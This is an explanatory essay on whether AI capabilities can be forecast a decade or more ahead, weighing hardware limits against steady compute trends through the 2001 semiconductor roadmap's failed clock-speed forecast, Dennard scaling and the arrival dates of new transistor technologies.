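# Can AI be forecast decades ahead when chips and transistor materials keep changing?

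## The dispute and how chips enter an AI forecast

AI forecasting means estimating how capable artificial intelligence will be at a future date, or when it will reach a given level. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Some forecasters survey experts or run prediction markets. Others extend measured trends, mostly in computing: how much arithmetic developers use to train an AI model, what that arithmetic costs, and how much it improves the model's performance. Forecasts based on these computing trends assume something about computer chips, even when the forecaster doesn't state it.

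People disagree about how much that assumption weakens a forecast. On the hardware-limits view, nobody can predict AI confidently over long periods, because AI runs on chips that improve through advances in materials and manufacturing that nobody can schedule. On the steady-trend view, the totals have grown regularly for decades while almost all the underlying technology changed, so a forecaster can extend the total without knowing which material or machine will produce the next increase.

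### Transistors, chips and training

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current flows through it, and a circuit of a few dozen transistors can add two small numbers. A chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors and the wiring between them. Manufacturers print the pattern with light, a process called photolithography. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip with thousands of small calculating units that work at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires the same simple calculation for every point on a screen. Training an AI model also consists mostly of repeated simple calculations, so AI developers adopted GPUs.

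The model is a set of adjustable numbers, billions of them for a chatbot. During training, the developer's computers feed it text, compare its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and shift the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More compute allows a larger model and more text, and so far it has lowered the model's error along fitted curves called scaling laws.

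Constantin, in *The Transistor Cliff*, an essay of June 2023 for the magazine Asterisk, breaks the compute of a training run into four parts:

compute = training time × number of processors × peak speed of each × share of that speed in actual use

The last term is 30 to 75 percent by her figures, because processors spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Nvidia's A100 GPU can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, so ten thousand of them running for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak would do about 10²⁵ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly twice that (cited in MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*).

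Better chips enter this formula through peak speed and through price, since developers can buy more chips when each one is cheaper. Price-performance, the amount of compute a dollar buys, covers both. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it as operations per second per dollar of GPU price, adjusted for inflation. The series compares all GPUs at the same numerical precision, so it leaves out whatever developers gain from the faster, less precise number formats on newer chips.

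Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, extrapolated from five years of data and projected 65,000 components on a chip by 1975, a doubling roughly every year. The projection held, according to *Moore's Law*, a history by the engineering society IEEE. In 1975 Moore revised the doubling period to about two years, which is the version people now quote. Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per processor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years.

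The 1975 revision changed the predicted doubling time for the number of components on a chip from one year to two. Over a decade, yearly doubling multiplies the count by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Anyone who kept extrapolating from yearly doubling after 1975 would have correctly predicted that counts would rise, but their forecast for 1985 would have been 32 times too high.

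Moore's law is also about the number of transistors on a chip, not speed or price, though for decades all three improved together. IEEE's *Exponential Computer-performance Scaling* explains that when engineers shrank a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k, they could fit k² as many in the same area, and each switched k times faster without extra heat per unit of area. This scaling lasted until the early 2000s. *What is Moore's Law?* (Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) reports that the computational capacity of computers doubled every year and a half from 1975 to 2009, faster than transistor counts did.

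### The case for each view

The hardware-limits view rests on physics, and Constantin describes two limits on how small a transistor can get. The first is heat. Once the energy needed to flip a switch is as small as the energy of molecules moving at random, the switch flips by itself. She cites an estimate that the shortest workable gate is 4 to 5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which she expected chipmakers to reach by 2030. The second is the wavelength of the light used to print circuits, a process called photolithography. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the chip industry's roadmap organisation, expected photolithography to reach its limit around 2029. New materials could push back the limit set by heat, and a team at Tsinghua University had reported a 0.34-nanometre transistor made from graphene and molybdenum disulfide. But that was one transistor in a laboratory, and nobody can say when,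 or whether, a given material will work in chips with hundreds of billions of them.

Compounding also makes forecasts diverge. In Constantin's middle scenario, with transistors stacked in layers, the peak speed of a GPU rises about 100,000-fold by 2040. In her pessimistic one, it rises 100-fold by 2030 and then stops. Both seemed possible to her in 2023, though they differ by a factor of about a thousand by 2040. Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, also asks readers to test claims about AGI against the physical reality of computation.

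One of Constantin's scenarios can already be tested. By her figures, the speed at which processors fetch data from memory had grown 30-fold in twenty years, while their arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. If memory speed kept growing that slowly, and developers would not let the time lost to it more than double, training compute could grow at most threefold by 2030. She wrote that GPT-5 would then arrive in 2040, but OpenAI released it in 2025. Compute is a better test than a model's name. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, shows that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that pace, compute passes her limit for 2030 in under a year. She offered this as one scenario among several and listed ways around the limit, including stacked memory and training methods that access memory less often.

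The steady-trend view depends on these workarounds. Progress doesn't rest on any single component, because when one route to better performance closes, companies with a great deal of money at stake push harder on the others. For example, Constantin's own essay reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and later rose. If price-performance depended only on cheap transistors, it should have stalled more than a decade ago, but Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. Some of the gain in AI hardware has come from design. Google's third-generation AI chip ran two to four times as fast as Nvidia's V100, even though it was made on an older process node (a generation of chip manufacturing).

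The weak point in this argument is that Moore's law takes more and more effort to sustain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, cites a finding that keeping it going takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Such a trend is a weaker basis for a forecast than one that continues on its own, because it can last only as long as companies are willing to pay for the effort.

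### What would count as a disagreement

Much of this dispute is unproductive because key terms such as "volatile" are vague. Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent a year is an average over a very uneven period. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to make up most new spending. Someone measuring only the first half would have concluded that progress had stalled. If "volatile" means uneven in this way, both sides can agree that chips are volatile, and the volatility barely affects a ten-year forecast. The hardware-limits view requires trend breaks, meaning lasting changes in the rate of improvement, that are both large and hard to foresee.

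A "long-range" forecast has to look about ten years ahead or more, because most of the chips that matter over the next two or three years are already designed. For the forecast to be "confident", the forecaster has to give a range in advance, outcomes have to land inside such ranges about as often as promised, and the range has to be narrow enough to guide a decision. How narrow a range is depends on whether it is measured in the quantity itself or in years of growth. A tenfold error equals one year of growth for a quantity that grows 10x a year, but nearly six years for one that grows 1.5x a year.

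An AI forecast can predict a direction, a rate or a date. The direction is that a dollar will buy more compute in 2036 than in 2026, which few on the hardware-limits side would dispute. The two views disagree about the rate, meaning how much more compute a dollar will buy. Forecasting a date, such as AGI by 2035, requires both a rate and an assumption about how much compute AGI takes, which has nothing to do with transistors. A missed date is therefore weak evidence that chips improved more slowly than forecast, unless someone checks whether the rate or the assumption was wrong.

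### How much of the growth comes from chips

Forecasters put all sources of progress on one scale called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the operations, effective compute triples without any new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022. If efficiency triples each year, the same model would need only about 1,000 in 2024.

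Genewein and colleagues split the yearly growth of effective compute into three factors. Hardware gives about 1.5x, a rate they say has held for six decades. Growing investment in that hardware gives about 2.5x, and better algorithms give about 3x. The product is 11.25x, which they conservatively round down to 10x. A total of 10x leaves about 2.7x for algorithms, and the calculations below use 2.7x.

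If hardware stopped improving, growth would fall from 10x a year to 6.7x. Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the fair way to measure each one's share of the growth. Hardware accounts for about 18 percent, investment for 40 percent and algorithms for 43 percent (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding). Investment cannot keep growing at this pace for long. Once it levels off, growth drops to 4x a year, and hardware's share rises to about 29 percent.

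Ten years at 1.5x a year multiplies price-performance by 58. Ten years at 1.2x multiplies it by 6. That is a ninefold gap from what looks like a small difference, and it is the sort of figure that makes the hardware-limits view persuasive. But within the total it shifts the calendar rather little, as these calculations from the same factors show:

| What changes | Yearly growth | Growth over ten years | Years to reach 10 billion-fold |
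|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10x | 10 billion-fold | 10 |
| Hardware slows to 1.2x | 8x | 1.1 billion-fold | 11.1 |
| Hardware stops improving | 6.7x | 170 million-fold | 12.1 |
| Investment stops growing | 4x | 1 million-fold | 16.6 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75x | 550,000-fold | 17.4 |
| Hardware and investment both stop | 2.7x | 18,000-fold | 23.5 |

A complete halt in hardware progress delays AI progress by about two years if spending keeps growing, and by about seven if spending has already levelled off. The hardware-limits view therefore gets stronger the further ahead one looks, because spending will have to level off at some point. Four technology companies were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure in 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Ten years of growth at 2.5x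 a year would take that to nearly $3 quadrillion, more than twenty times the yearly output of the world economy. The 10x rate will therefore slow well before then, whatever happens to transistors. MacAskill and Moorhouse include such a slowdown in their moderate scenario, where effective training compute grows about 5x a year over the coming decade, down from more than 10x. After ten years, growth at 5x a year yields about a thousand times less compute than growth at 10x.

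Published estimates of the hardware rate are fairly close together: 1.3x a year in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 1.35x in MacAskill and Moorhouse, 1.37x in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), 1.4x in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) and 1.49x on Epoch AI's dashboard. Most of them rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. Over a decade, growth of 1.3x to 1.5x a year compounds to between 14-fold and 58-fold. For algorithms, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x a year, which compounds to a far wider range, from about 1,000-fold to 60 million-fold.

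Small differences in yearly growth do compound into factors of thousands, as the hardware-limits view holds. Within a decade, though, those factors come mainly from algorithms. Genewein and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, where they write that every factor is considerably uncertain, "perhaps least" Moore's law. If that is right, the hardware-limits view bases its doubt on the steadiest of the three inputs. The remark is only a parenthesis, with no statistics to support it, and they also warn that under exponential growth "uncertainty margins rapidly explode". They think the total is hard to predict, but they don't attribute most of the uncertainty to chips.

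Even recent growth in training compute is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a 90 percent interval of 1.5x to 11.8x for yearly growth between 2022 and 2024. The interval is wide because outsiders have to guess how much compute the largest runs used. This uncertainty is about what companies did, so research on transistor materials could not reduce it.

The best reply for the hardware-limits side is that the 18 percent is an accounting share. It assumes that investment and algorithmic progress would continue at the same pace if chips stalled, and they might not. Investors may lose interest when a dollar stops buying more computing power each year. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of about two thirds for compute's share of research spending. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon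 Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and models growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete as proportional to growth in compute. If the factors depend on one another like this, a hardware stall would slow AI progress more than the table shows. How much more is an open question that the table's arithmetic can't settle.

### A review of the forecasting methods

Sarma and colleagues published their review of AGI forecasting with RAND, a US research organisation, in April 2026. Language models drafted most of the text, while the researchers set its direction and checked the citations. The researchers say it is not a systematic review, and it is more useful as a list of considerations than as new evidence.

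In favour of extending trends, they point out that the method starts from observable data and has done reasonably well in neighbouring fields, with Moore's law as their example. Several trends can also check one another. Confidence should rise if compute, test scores and the length of tasks AI can finish all point the same way, and it is a warning if they diverge.

Their first objection is that the method assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. They also doubt that measures such as a model's error or its test scores track general intelligence. Developers tune their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data, so a rising score may mean little. The first objection applies equally to chips. The others concern the step from compute to capability, and they would remain even if every chip arrived on schedule.

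The review rates the robustness of trends in compute and capital investment as "High", the continuation of scaling laws as "Medium", and predictions of specific dates as "Low". According to a note under the table, these ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurately they predict anything. A trend that is well measured and confirmed by several sources could still be about to change. The ratings therefore don't show that the steady-trend view is right about rates or that the sceptics are right about dates.

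In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047. Sarma and colleagues regard the shift toward earlier dates as robust because prediction markets and compute-based models moved the same way, but they advise decision-makers not to rely heavily on any particular year.

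Moore's law is also difficult to use as evidence, because part of its regularity came from thousands of engineers working to a shared timetable. Moore himself called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every chipmaker knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The industry wrote the law into its technology roadmaps, and companies planned their research around them. This coordination supports the steady-trend view for as long as the timetable holds, but it is little help in predicting what happens when companies can no longer afford to keep to it.

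According to the review, nobody has a track record in forecasting AGI, because AGI has not arrived. The review cites an earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Trend extrapolation can therefore be tested only on quantities whose outcomes are already known, such as the speed of a chip or the cost of making one.

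## The 2001 chip roadmap and its clock-speed forecast

The chip industry's 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) made forecasts reaching fifteen years ahead. Its forecast of processor speed went wrong within about four years, but its forecasts of how many transistors would fit on a chip held up better, even though the same people made both.

### Who wrote the roadmap

The roadmap started as an American project, coordinated by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers. After editions in 1992, 1994 and 1997, the association invited its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join in 1998. The 839 experts who volunteered their time for the 2001 edition were well placed to forecast chips. A little over half worked for chipmakers, and nearly all the rest worked for equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes, according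 to figures in the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001).

Twelve working groups each covered a part of the business, such as lithography, packaging or circuit design. A central committee drew up a table of headline figures, and each group worked out what its field would have to deliver to meet them. The tables give a value for every year to 2007 and then for 2010, 2013 and 2016.

The authors also coloured the cells. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that nobody knew how to manufacture the thing. People in the industry called the red cells "red bricks", and the date at which red cells threatened to block further progress was the "red brick wall". *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), lecture slides by the engineer who chaired the design group, also defines a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars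 of research. In 1999 the authors expected the industry to reach the wall in 2005, but two years later they thought this could happen as early as 2003.

A red cell could mean that the industry would reach the value eventually, perhaps late, after a breakthrough. It could also mean that the industry would never reach it, because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or because progress would end. The roadmap warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation".

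### The forecast and the outcome

A processor's circuits complete one step of work at each tick of a clock, an electrical signal that ticks billions of times a second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks a second. The roadmap's clock speed for 2001 was 1.7 GHz. It was forecast to double about every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that, reaching 11.5 GHz in 2010, 19.3 GHz in 2013 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

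This was already a slowdown, since clock speeds had been doubling about every two years, or growing 41 percent a year. *System Drivers* (2001), the ITRS chapter on the products that push chip technology forward, explained why that pace couldn't last. About half of the historical gain had come from transistors, which switched roughly 1.4 times faster with each process node. Designers had gained another factor of 1.4 by splitting the work into more, shorter stages, so that each clock cycle had less to do, much as a factory can speed up an assembly line by adding stations.

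Engineers measure a clock tick by how many simple logic gates can switch, one after another, before the next tick. That number had fallen from 32 to 26 in a single generation. The 2001 roadmap predicted that it would stop falling at 16, because a tick has to leave enough time to add two numbers or fetch one from nearby memory, and because splitting the work into more stages adds overhead. From about 2005 on, clocks would speed up only as fast as transistors did, at around 17 percent a year. The roadmap was right to predict a break in the trend, and had good reasons for it, but it wrongly assumed that clocks could keep up with faster transistors.

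The forecast was still close after three years. The roadmap's table gives 4.0 GHz for 2004, and Intel released a 3.8 GHz Xeon processor that November. Clock speeds then stalled. In a December talk to engineers, Naffziger (2006) showed the curve flattening at around 4 GHz and pointed to power limits. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014), standard commercial processors had not doubled the Xeon's speed ten years after its release. The roadmap's figures imply about 22 GHz for 2014, at least 2.9 times the actual speed. They also imply that processors would pass twice the Xeon's speed in late 2007, so by 2014 the industry was more than six years behind the forecast.

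The roadmap was cautious for its time. In April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, said he would cite 30 GHz for 2010, more than twice the roadmap's figure for that year.

Later editions brought the growth rate down in steps. Kahng, in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, described these revisions in 2013:

| Edition | Expected growth in clock speed | Reason for the rate |
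|---|---|---|
| Before 2001 | 41% a year | Historical trend |
| 2001 | 17% a year, once ticks could get no shorter in gate delays | Speed of transistors |
| 2007 | 8% a year | Limit of 130 watts per chip |
| 2011, for 2013 onward | 4% a year | Leakage current |

Over fifteen years, growth of 41 percent a year multiplies clock speed by about 180. Growth of 4 percent multiplies it by 1.8.

In 2001 the authors gave three reasons for slower growth in clock speed: the shortest pulse a clock can produce, the overhead of extra stages, and the time that basic operations take. A limit on total power was added to the list only in 2007, about three years after clock speeds had stalled. But the authors had already warned in the 2001 chapter that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 20 times over by 2016. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*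 (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002), a magazine summary by six of the contributors, put the excess at more than 25 times.

The 2001 roadmap acknowledged the power problem but treated it as a challenge for designers to solve and left it out of the model that produced the clock speeds. It also assumed that customers would accept hotter chips, with the allowable power of a high-performance processor rising from 130 watts in 2001 to 288 watts in 2016. By 2007, the roadmap instead assumed that the market would not accept more than 130 watts.

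### Why smaller transistors stopped running faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published rules for shrinking transistors without making the chip hotter. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) points out that without such rules, adding ever more transistors would eventually have melted the chip. The rules depend on a formula for the power a transistor uses when it switches:

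switching power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is the charge that the transistor and its wiring hold per volt. Voltage is squared because a higher voltage moves more charge and also gives each unit of charge more energy.

If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, each transistor takes up 0.49 of its former area, so the same piece of silicon holds 2.04 times as many. Capacitance falls to 0.7, and the transistors can switch 1.43 times as fast. Under Dennard's rules the voltage also falls to 0.7, so each transistor uses 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of its former power. With 2.04 times as many transistors, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same, and the chip gets faster without needing more cooling.

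If the voltage stays where it was, each transistor uses 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1.00 times its former power. There are still 2.04 times as many, so the heat doubles. For an imaginary chip that starts with 100 million transistors, 1 volt, 3 GHz and 100 watts, one shrink works out like this:

| | Before | Voltage falls | Voltage stays | Voltage and clock both stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (millions) | 100 | 204 | 204 | 204 |
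| Voltage | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clock (GHz) | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Power (watts) | 100 | 100 | 204 | 143 |

Even without a faster clock, the chip in the last column uses 43 percent more power than before. To get back to 100 watts, its designers would have to slow the clock to 2.1 GHz or leave part of the chip idle.

Chipmakers had been breaking Dennard's rules for years. According to the 2001 ITRS chapter, each generation had cut the voltage by only 15% while doubling the clock speed. At those rates, the formula gives a rough doubling of heat per square millimetre every generation. The industry could tolerate this while chips still ran cool. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research labs, presented a chart comparing the heat of processors with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

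The roadmap's clock speeds therefore needed a steep fall in supply voltage, from 1.1 volts in 2001 to a planned 0.4 in 2016. Leakage current made this reduction difficult. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold. So when engineers lower the supply voltage, they must also lower the threshold to keep the transistor fast. But a transistor still leaks a little current when its gate voltage is below the threshold, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

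The roadmap's figures, which Kahng put on his 2002 slides, had the threshold of a high-performance transistor falling from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 volts in 2007, while leakage per micrometre of transistor width rose a hundredfold. By 2016 the threshold would be 0.003 volts, with leakage another ten times higher. A transistor with a threshold that low barely works as a switch, and a server chip was to have about 32 times as many transistors as in 2001. Leakage flows even when a transistor is idle, so it uses up part of the power budget without doing any work. Semiconductor Engineering attributes the absence of a 30 GHz processor to power, and in particular to leakage, which had become obvious by the 65-nanometre generation.

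Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate. That layer was already less than 2 nanometres thick in 2001, thin enough for electrons to pass through. Chipmakers later reduced this leak with new gate materials.

The physics was already known. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that a transistor's behaviour below its threshold voltage does not scale with its size. It was uncertain whether anyone would find a way around the problem in time. Naffziger reminded his audience that new technology had solved the industry's power problems before, when chipmakers twice switched to a new kind of transistor circuit. An engineer in 2001 therefore had some reason to expect another solution, but no replacement for the silicon transistor arrived in time for the clock-speed forecast to come true.

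### Transistor size and density

The roadmap's record on size is better, and some of its errors underestimated progress. The 1994 edition predicted a new generation every three years, but the industry delivered one every two. The 2001 edition again predicted a return to three years, to which Kahng's slide on memory chips adds, "but….so we have said before". Semiconductor Engineering confirms that manufacturers tended to release new nodes ahead of the roadmap's schedule. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because node names gradually stopped corresponding to any dimension on the chip.

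The roadmap projected that the number of transistors on a processor would double with each generation, or every three years from 2001. For a server chip, this meant 276 million transistors in 2001 and 8.8 billion in 2016. In 2013 Kahng judged that the 2009 version of the model behind these counts was still accurate. However, the model assumed that server chips measured 260 square millimetres, and recent ones had grown to about 530. If the count was right and the chip was twice as large, density was only about half what the model implied. The ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) acknowledges a slowdown in density and suggests that better design could partly offset it in the near term.

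The twofold error in density and the threefold error in clock speed differ more when measured in years. When density doubles every three years, a twofold error means a three-year delay. Clock speed was more than six years late by 2014 and falling further behind, because it had almost stopped growing.

The forecast for gate length, the most ambitious of the size forecasts, was less accurate. The roadmap predicted that gate length would shrink from 65 nanometres in 2001 to 9 in 2016. Allan (2010), an Intel engineer who worked on the roadmap, presented a revised trend in which gate length stayed flat through 2008 and 2009.

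In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presented first results in October from a database of processors that he and colleagues at MIT have built. His chart compares the geometric mean of the transistor counts of each year's CPUs (general-purpose processors) from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. The counts have fallen behind that line, and Koomey concludes that Moore's law "is definitely slowing".

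This seems to contradict Our World in Data's average of one doubling every 2.03 years. That average depends only on the counts for 1971 and 2021, so a slowdown near the end barely changes it. Koomey's data also extend four years later, and a few enormous chips raise a geometric mean less than an arithmetic mean.

The slowdown means that extrapolations of two-year doubling were too high, but the 2001 roadmap did forecast a change in that direction. Over fifteen years, doubling every two years gives a 181-fold increase, while doubling every three years gives a 32-fold increase. Koomey's chart covers CPUs, but most AI runs on GPUs, so the chart doesn't show how fast AI chips are gaining transistors.

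### The turn to parallel chips

Chipmakers could no longer make one processor much faster, but they could still put several on a chip. The 2001 roadmap also forecast chips with multiple cores, each a processor in its own right, with the number of cores doubling every generation. One reason for this forecast was that bigger cores had become a poor use of silicon. By Pollack's rule of thumb, a new design took two to three times the area of the old one and performed only 1.4 to 1.6 times as well.

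Their other reason was power. In a footnote, they calculated that two cores at half the speed and half the voltage do the same work as one core at full speed, for a quarter of the power. This saving again depends on lower voltage, but parallel chips can do more work per watt even without it. In the last column of the table above, 2.04 times as many transistors switch at the old speed for 1.43 times the power, so work per watt is 1.43 times what it was. Under Dennard's rules it would have been 2.9 times. Progress continued, but more slowly and only for programs that could use many cores at once.

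Most of the calculations in AI training don't have to wait for one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second. To match it, a chip running at the 28.8 GHz forecast for 2016 would have to do about 11,000 operations per clock cycle. Hennessy (2026) explains in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that chips specialised for one kind of task prevailed because they apply one instruction to many numbers at once, which lets them spend a smaller share of their energy on handling instructions and do more arithmetic for each memory access.

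This history gives considerable support to the hardware-limits side. The clock-speed trend had held for about fifteen years, and the best-informed people in the field extended it with care, but it broke almost immediately because of a material's electrical behaviour. Getting past that limit depended on an invention that nobody could schedule.

The failed forecast, though, was of one component's speed. In the figures from Roser, Ritchie and Mathieu, computational capacity doubled every year and a half through 2009, five years after clock speeds stalled. The steady-trend view recommends extrapolating total computing capacity without asking how chips will supply it, and someone who did this in 2001 would have done far better than someone who extrapolated clock speed.

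This defence relies on hindsight to pick the right quantity. Clock speed was an obvious measure of progress in 2001. Many programs cannot divide their work among thousands of cores, and for their users the trend did break. Nobody in 2001 could be sure that AI programs would be able to. They may be able to partly because researchers adopted methods that suited the hardware they could get. If so, AI compute grew partly because researchers were flexible, as well as chipmakers.

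### Prediction or target

How much the failure counts against forecasting also depends on whether the roadmap was a forecast. The foreword to the 2001 edition states that the document "predicts the main trends" in the industry, and a note to the tables describes the dates as best current estimates. But the introduction presents the roadmap as a challenge, asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law. Kahng listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the tensions in the process.

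The headline figures came partly from economics. The cost of a transistor had been falling by 25 to 30 percent a year, and the 2001 roadmap assumed that the market would keep demanding this. It set a target of 29 percent, and the working groups were asked what meeting it would take. The headline table was also meant to offset the groups' tendency to be conservative about their own fields. JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, explained in its review of the 2001 edition that the values were set high to continue past trends and encourage bold efforts.

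Some of the exaggeration was deliberate. Kahng told an engineering conference in 2002, in *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks*, that an industry that needs something by a certain year will ask its suppliers for it a year earlier, to be safe. Clock speeds had visibly flattened by 2007, but that year's edition of the roadmap still forecast growth of 8 percent a year. Kahng recalls in a footnote that its writers thought a figure of zero would stall innovation that other kinds of chip needed. To keep power flat at that growth rate, they had to assume that the switching activity on a chip would fall by 5 percent a year, an assumption he describes as "magic".

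The 8 percent figure was therefore at least partly meant to keep engineers working, and it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. The 2001 figures are harder to excuse. The one for 2004 came within about 5 percent of that year's Xeon, and Intel's chief technology officer had publicly promised more than the roadmap forecast. People in the industry seem to have believed the 2001 figures. But the roadmap gave no ranges or probabilities, so it doesn't count as a confident forecast.

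If the roadmap was a target, its successes also count for less as forecasts, because the industry was working to meet its dates. Coordination works best on problems that money and effort can solve, such as building a machine that prints finer lines. It could not stop leakage from rising as the threshold voltage fell.

The roadmap ended about ten years ago, after 25 years, because it had become "too hard" in Hennessy's words, and the time between process nodes has been increasing. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems replaced it. The essay *the pace of progress 4 years later* reports that several of the new roadmap's milestones have slipped significantly, partly because manufacturers can now gain as much from packaging chips together as from packing their wires more tightly. The slipped dates alone therefore don't show that chips are improving more slowly.

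## New transistor materials and when they reach the factory

The 2001 clock-speed forecast failed because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage of silicon transistors, and nobody found a replacement in time. Researchers were already working on new materials and transistor shapes in 2001. Some of these have since reached the factory, so we can compare the promised dates with when production began.

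### How a gate works and where it leaks

Current flows through a transistor between two terminals, the source and the drain, along a strip of silicon called the channel. The gate lies over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. With no voltage on the gate, the channel of an n-type transistor has almost no free electrons, so hardly any current flows. A positive gate voltage attracts electrons to the surface of the channel, where they form a conducting layer. A p-type transistor conducts when the gate voltage is low. Logic circuits pair the two types so that one is off whenever the other is on, which keeps the current small while the circuit is idle.

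The gate and the channel form a capacitor. How much charge a given gate voltage draws into each square nanometre of channel depends on

capacitance per unit of area = κ × ε₀ ÷ thickness of the insulator

Here ε₀ is a physical constant, and κ describes how strongly the insulating material responds to an electric field. For decades the insulator was silicon dioxide, with a κ of 3.9, and engineers gave the gate more control over the channel by making this layer thinner. By the early 2000s Intel's layer was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five layers of atoms. Electrons can leak through such a thin barrier even when they lack the energy to get over it, an effect called tunnelling. This leakage grows roughly tenfold each time the layer is thinned by 0.2 nanometres.

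Current also leaks along the channel. When the source and drain are close together, the drain's voltage reaches into the channel and pulls electrons through, even when the gate is off. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* explains that a shorter channel must therefore also be thinner, so that no current can flow out of the gate's reach. (imec is a Belgian research centre where rival chipmakers and toolmakers develop manufacturing methods together.) But electrons move less easily through very thin silicon. In channels shorter than 10 nanometres, imec expects that silicon thin enough to stop the leak will carry too little current when the transistor is on.

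### Three changes that reached production

Hafnium dioxide has a κ of about 20, so a layer of it can be five times as thick as a silicon dioxide layer and give the gate the same control. Far fewer electrons tunnel through the thicker layer. Groups at the University of Texas and at Texas Instruments published results on hafnium-based insulators in 1999. The new insulator worked badly with silicon gates, so chipmakers also had to switch to metal gates. In November 2003 Intel announced a working combination and planned to use it in 2007. It began selling the chips in November 2007.

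In a fin-shaped transistor, the channel stands up from the chip and the gate covers three sides of it instead of only the top, which reduces leakage along the channel. Digh Hisamoto and his colleagues at Hitachi built one in 1989, and a group at Berkeley developed the idea in the late 1990s. In 2003 Intel said its version could go into production as early as 2007, but volume production began only in late 2011. Most of the industry followed around the 14-nanometre node, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026).

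Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography changes how the pattern is printed on a chip, not the transistor itself. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, where older machines use 193. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses with mirrors. Engineers also needed many years to build a light source bright enough for a factory. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telecoms company NTT showed the first images in 1986. In 2001, when US national laboratories finished a full-size prototype with money from Intel and other chipmakers, its backers expected production in 2005. In January 2017, An Steegen of imec hoped EUV would be ready for the 7-nanometre node, and this forecast was right, as EUV entered volume production at that node in 2019.

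| Change | First laboratory result | Date promised | Volume production | Years from laboratory to factory | Years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium-based insulator | 1999 | 2007 (said in 2003) | 2007 | 8 | 0 |
| Fin-shaped transistor | 1989 | 2007 at the earliest (said in 2003) | 2011 | 22 | 4 |
| EUV lithography | 1986 | 2005 (said in 2001) | 2019 | 33 | 14 |

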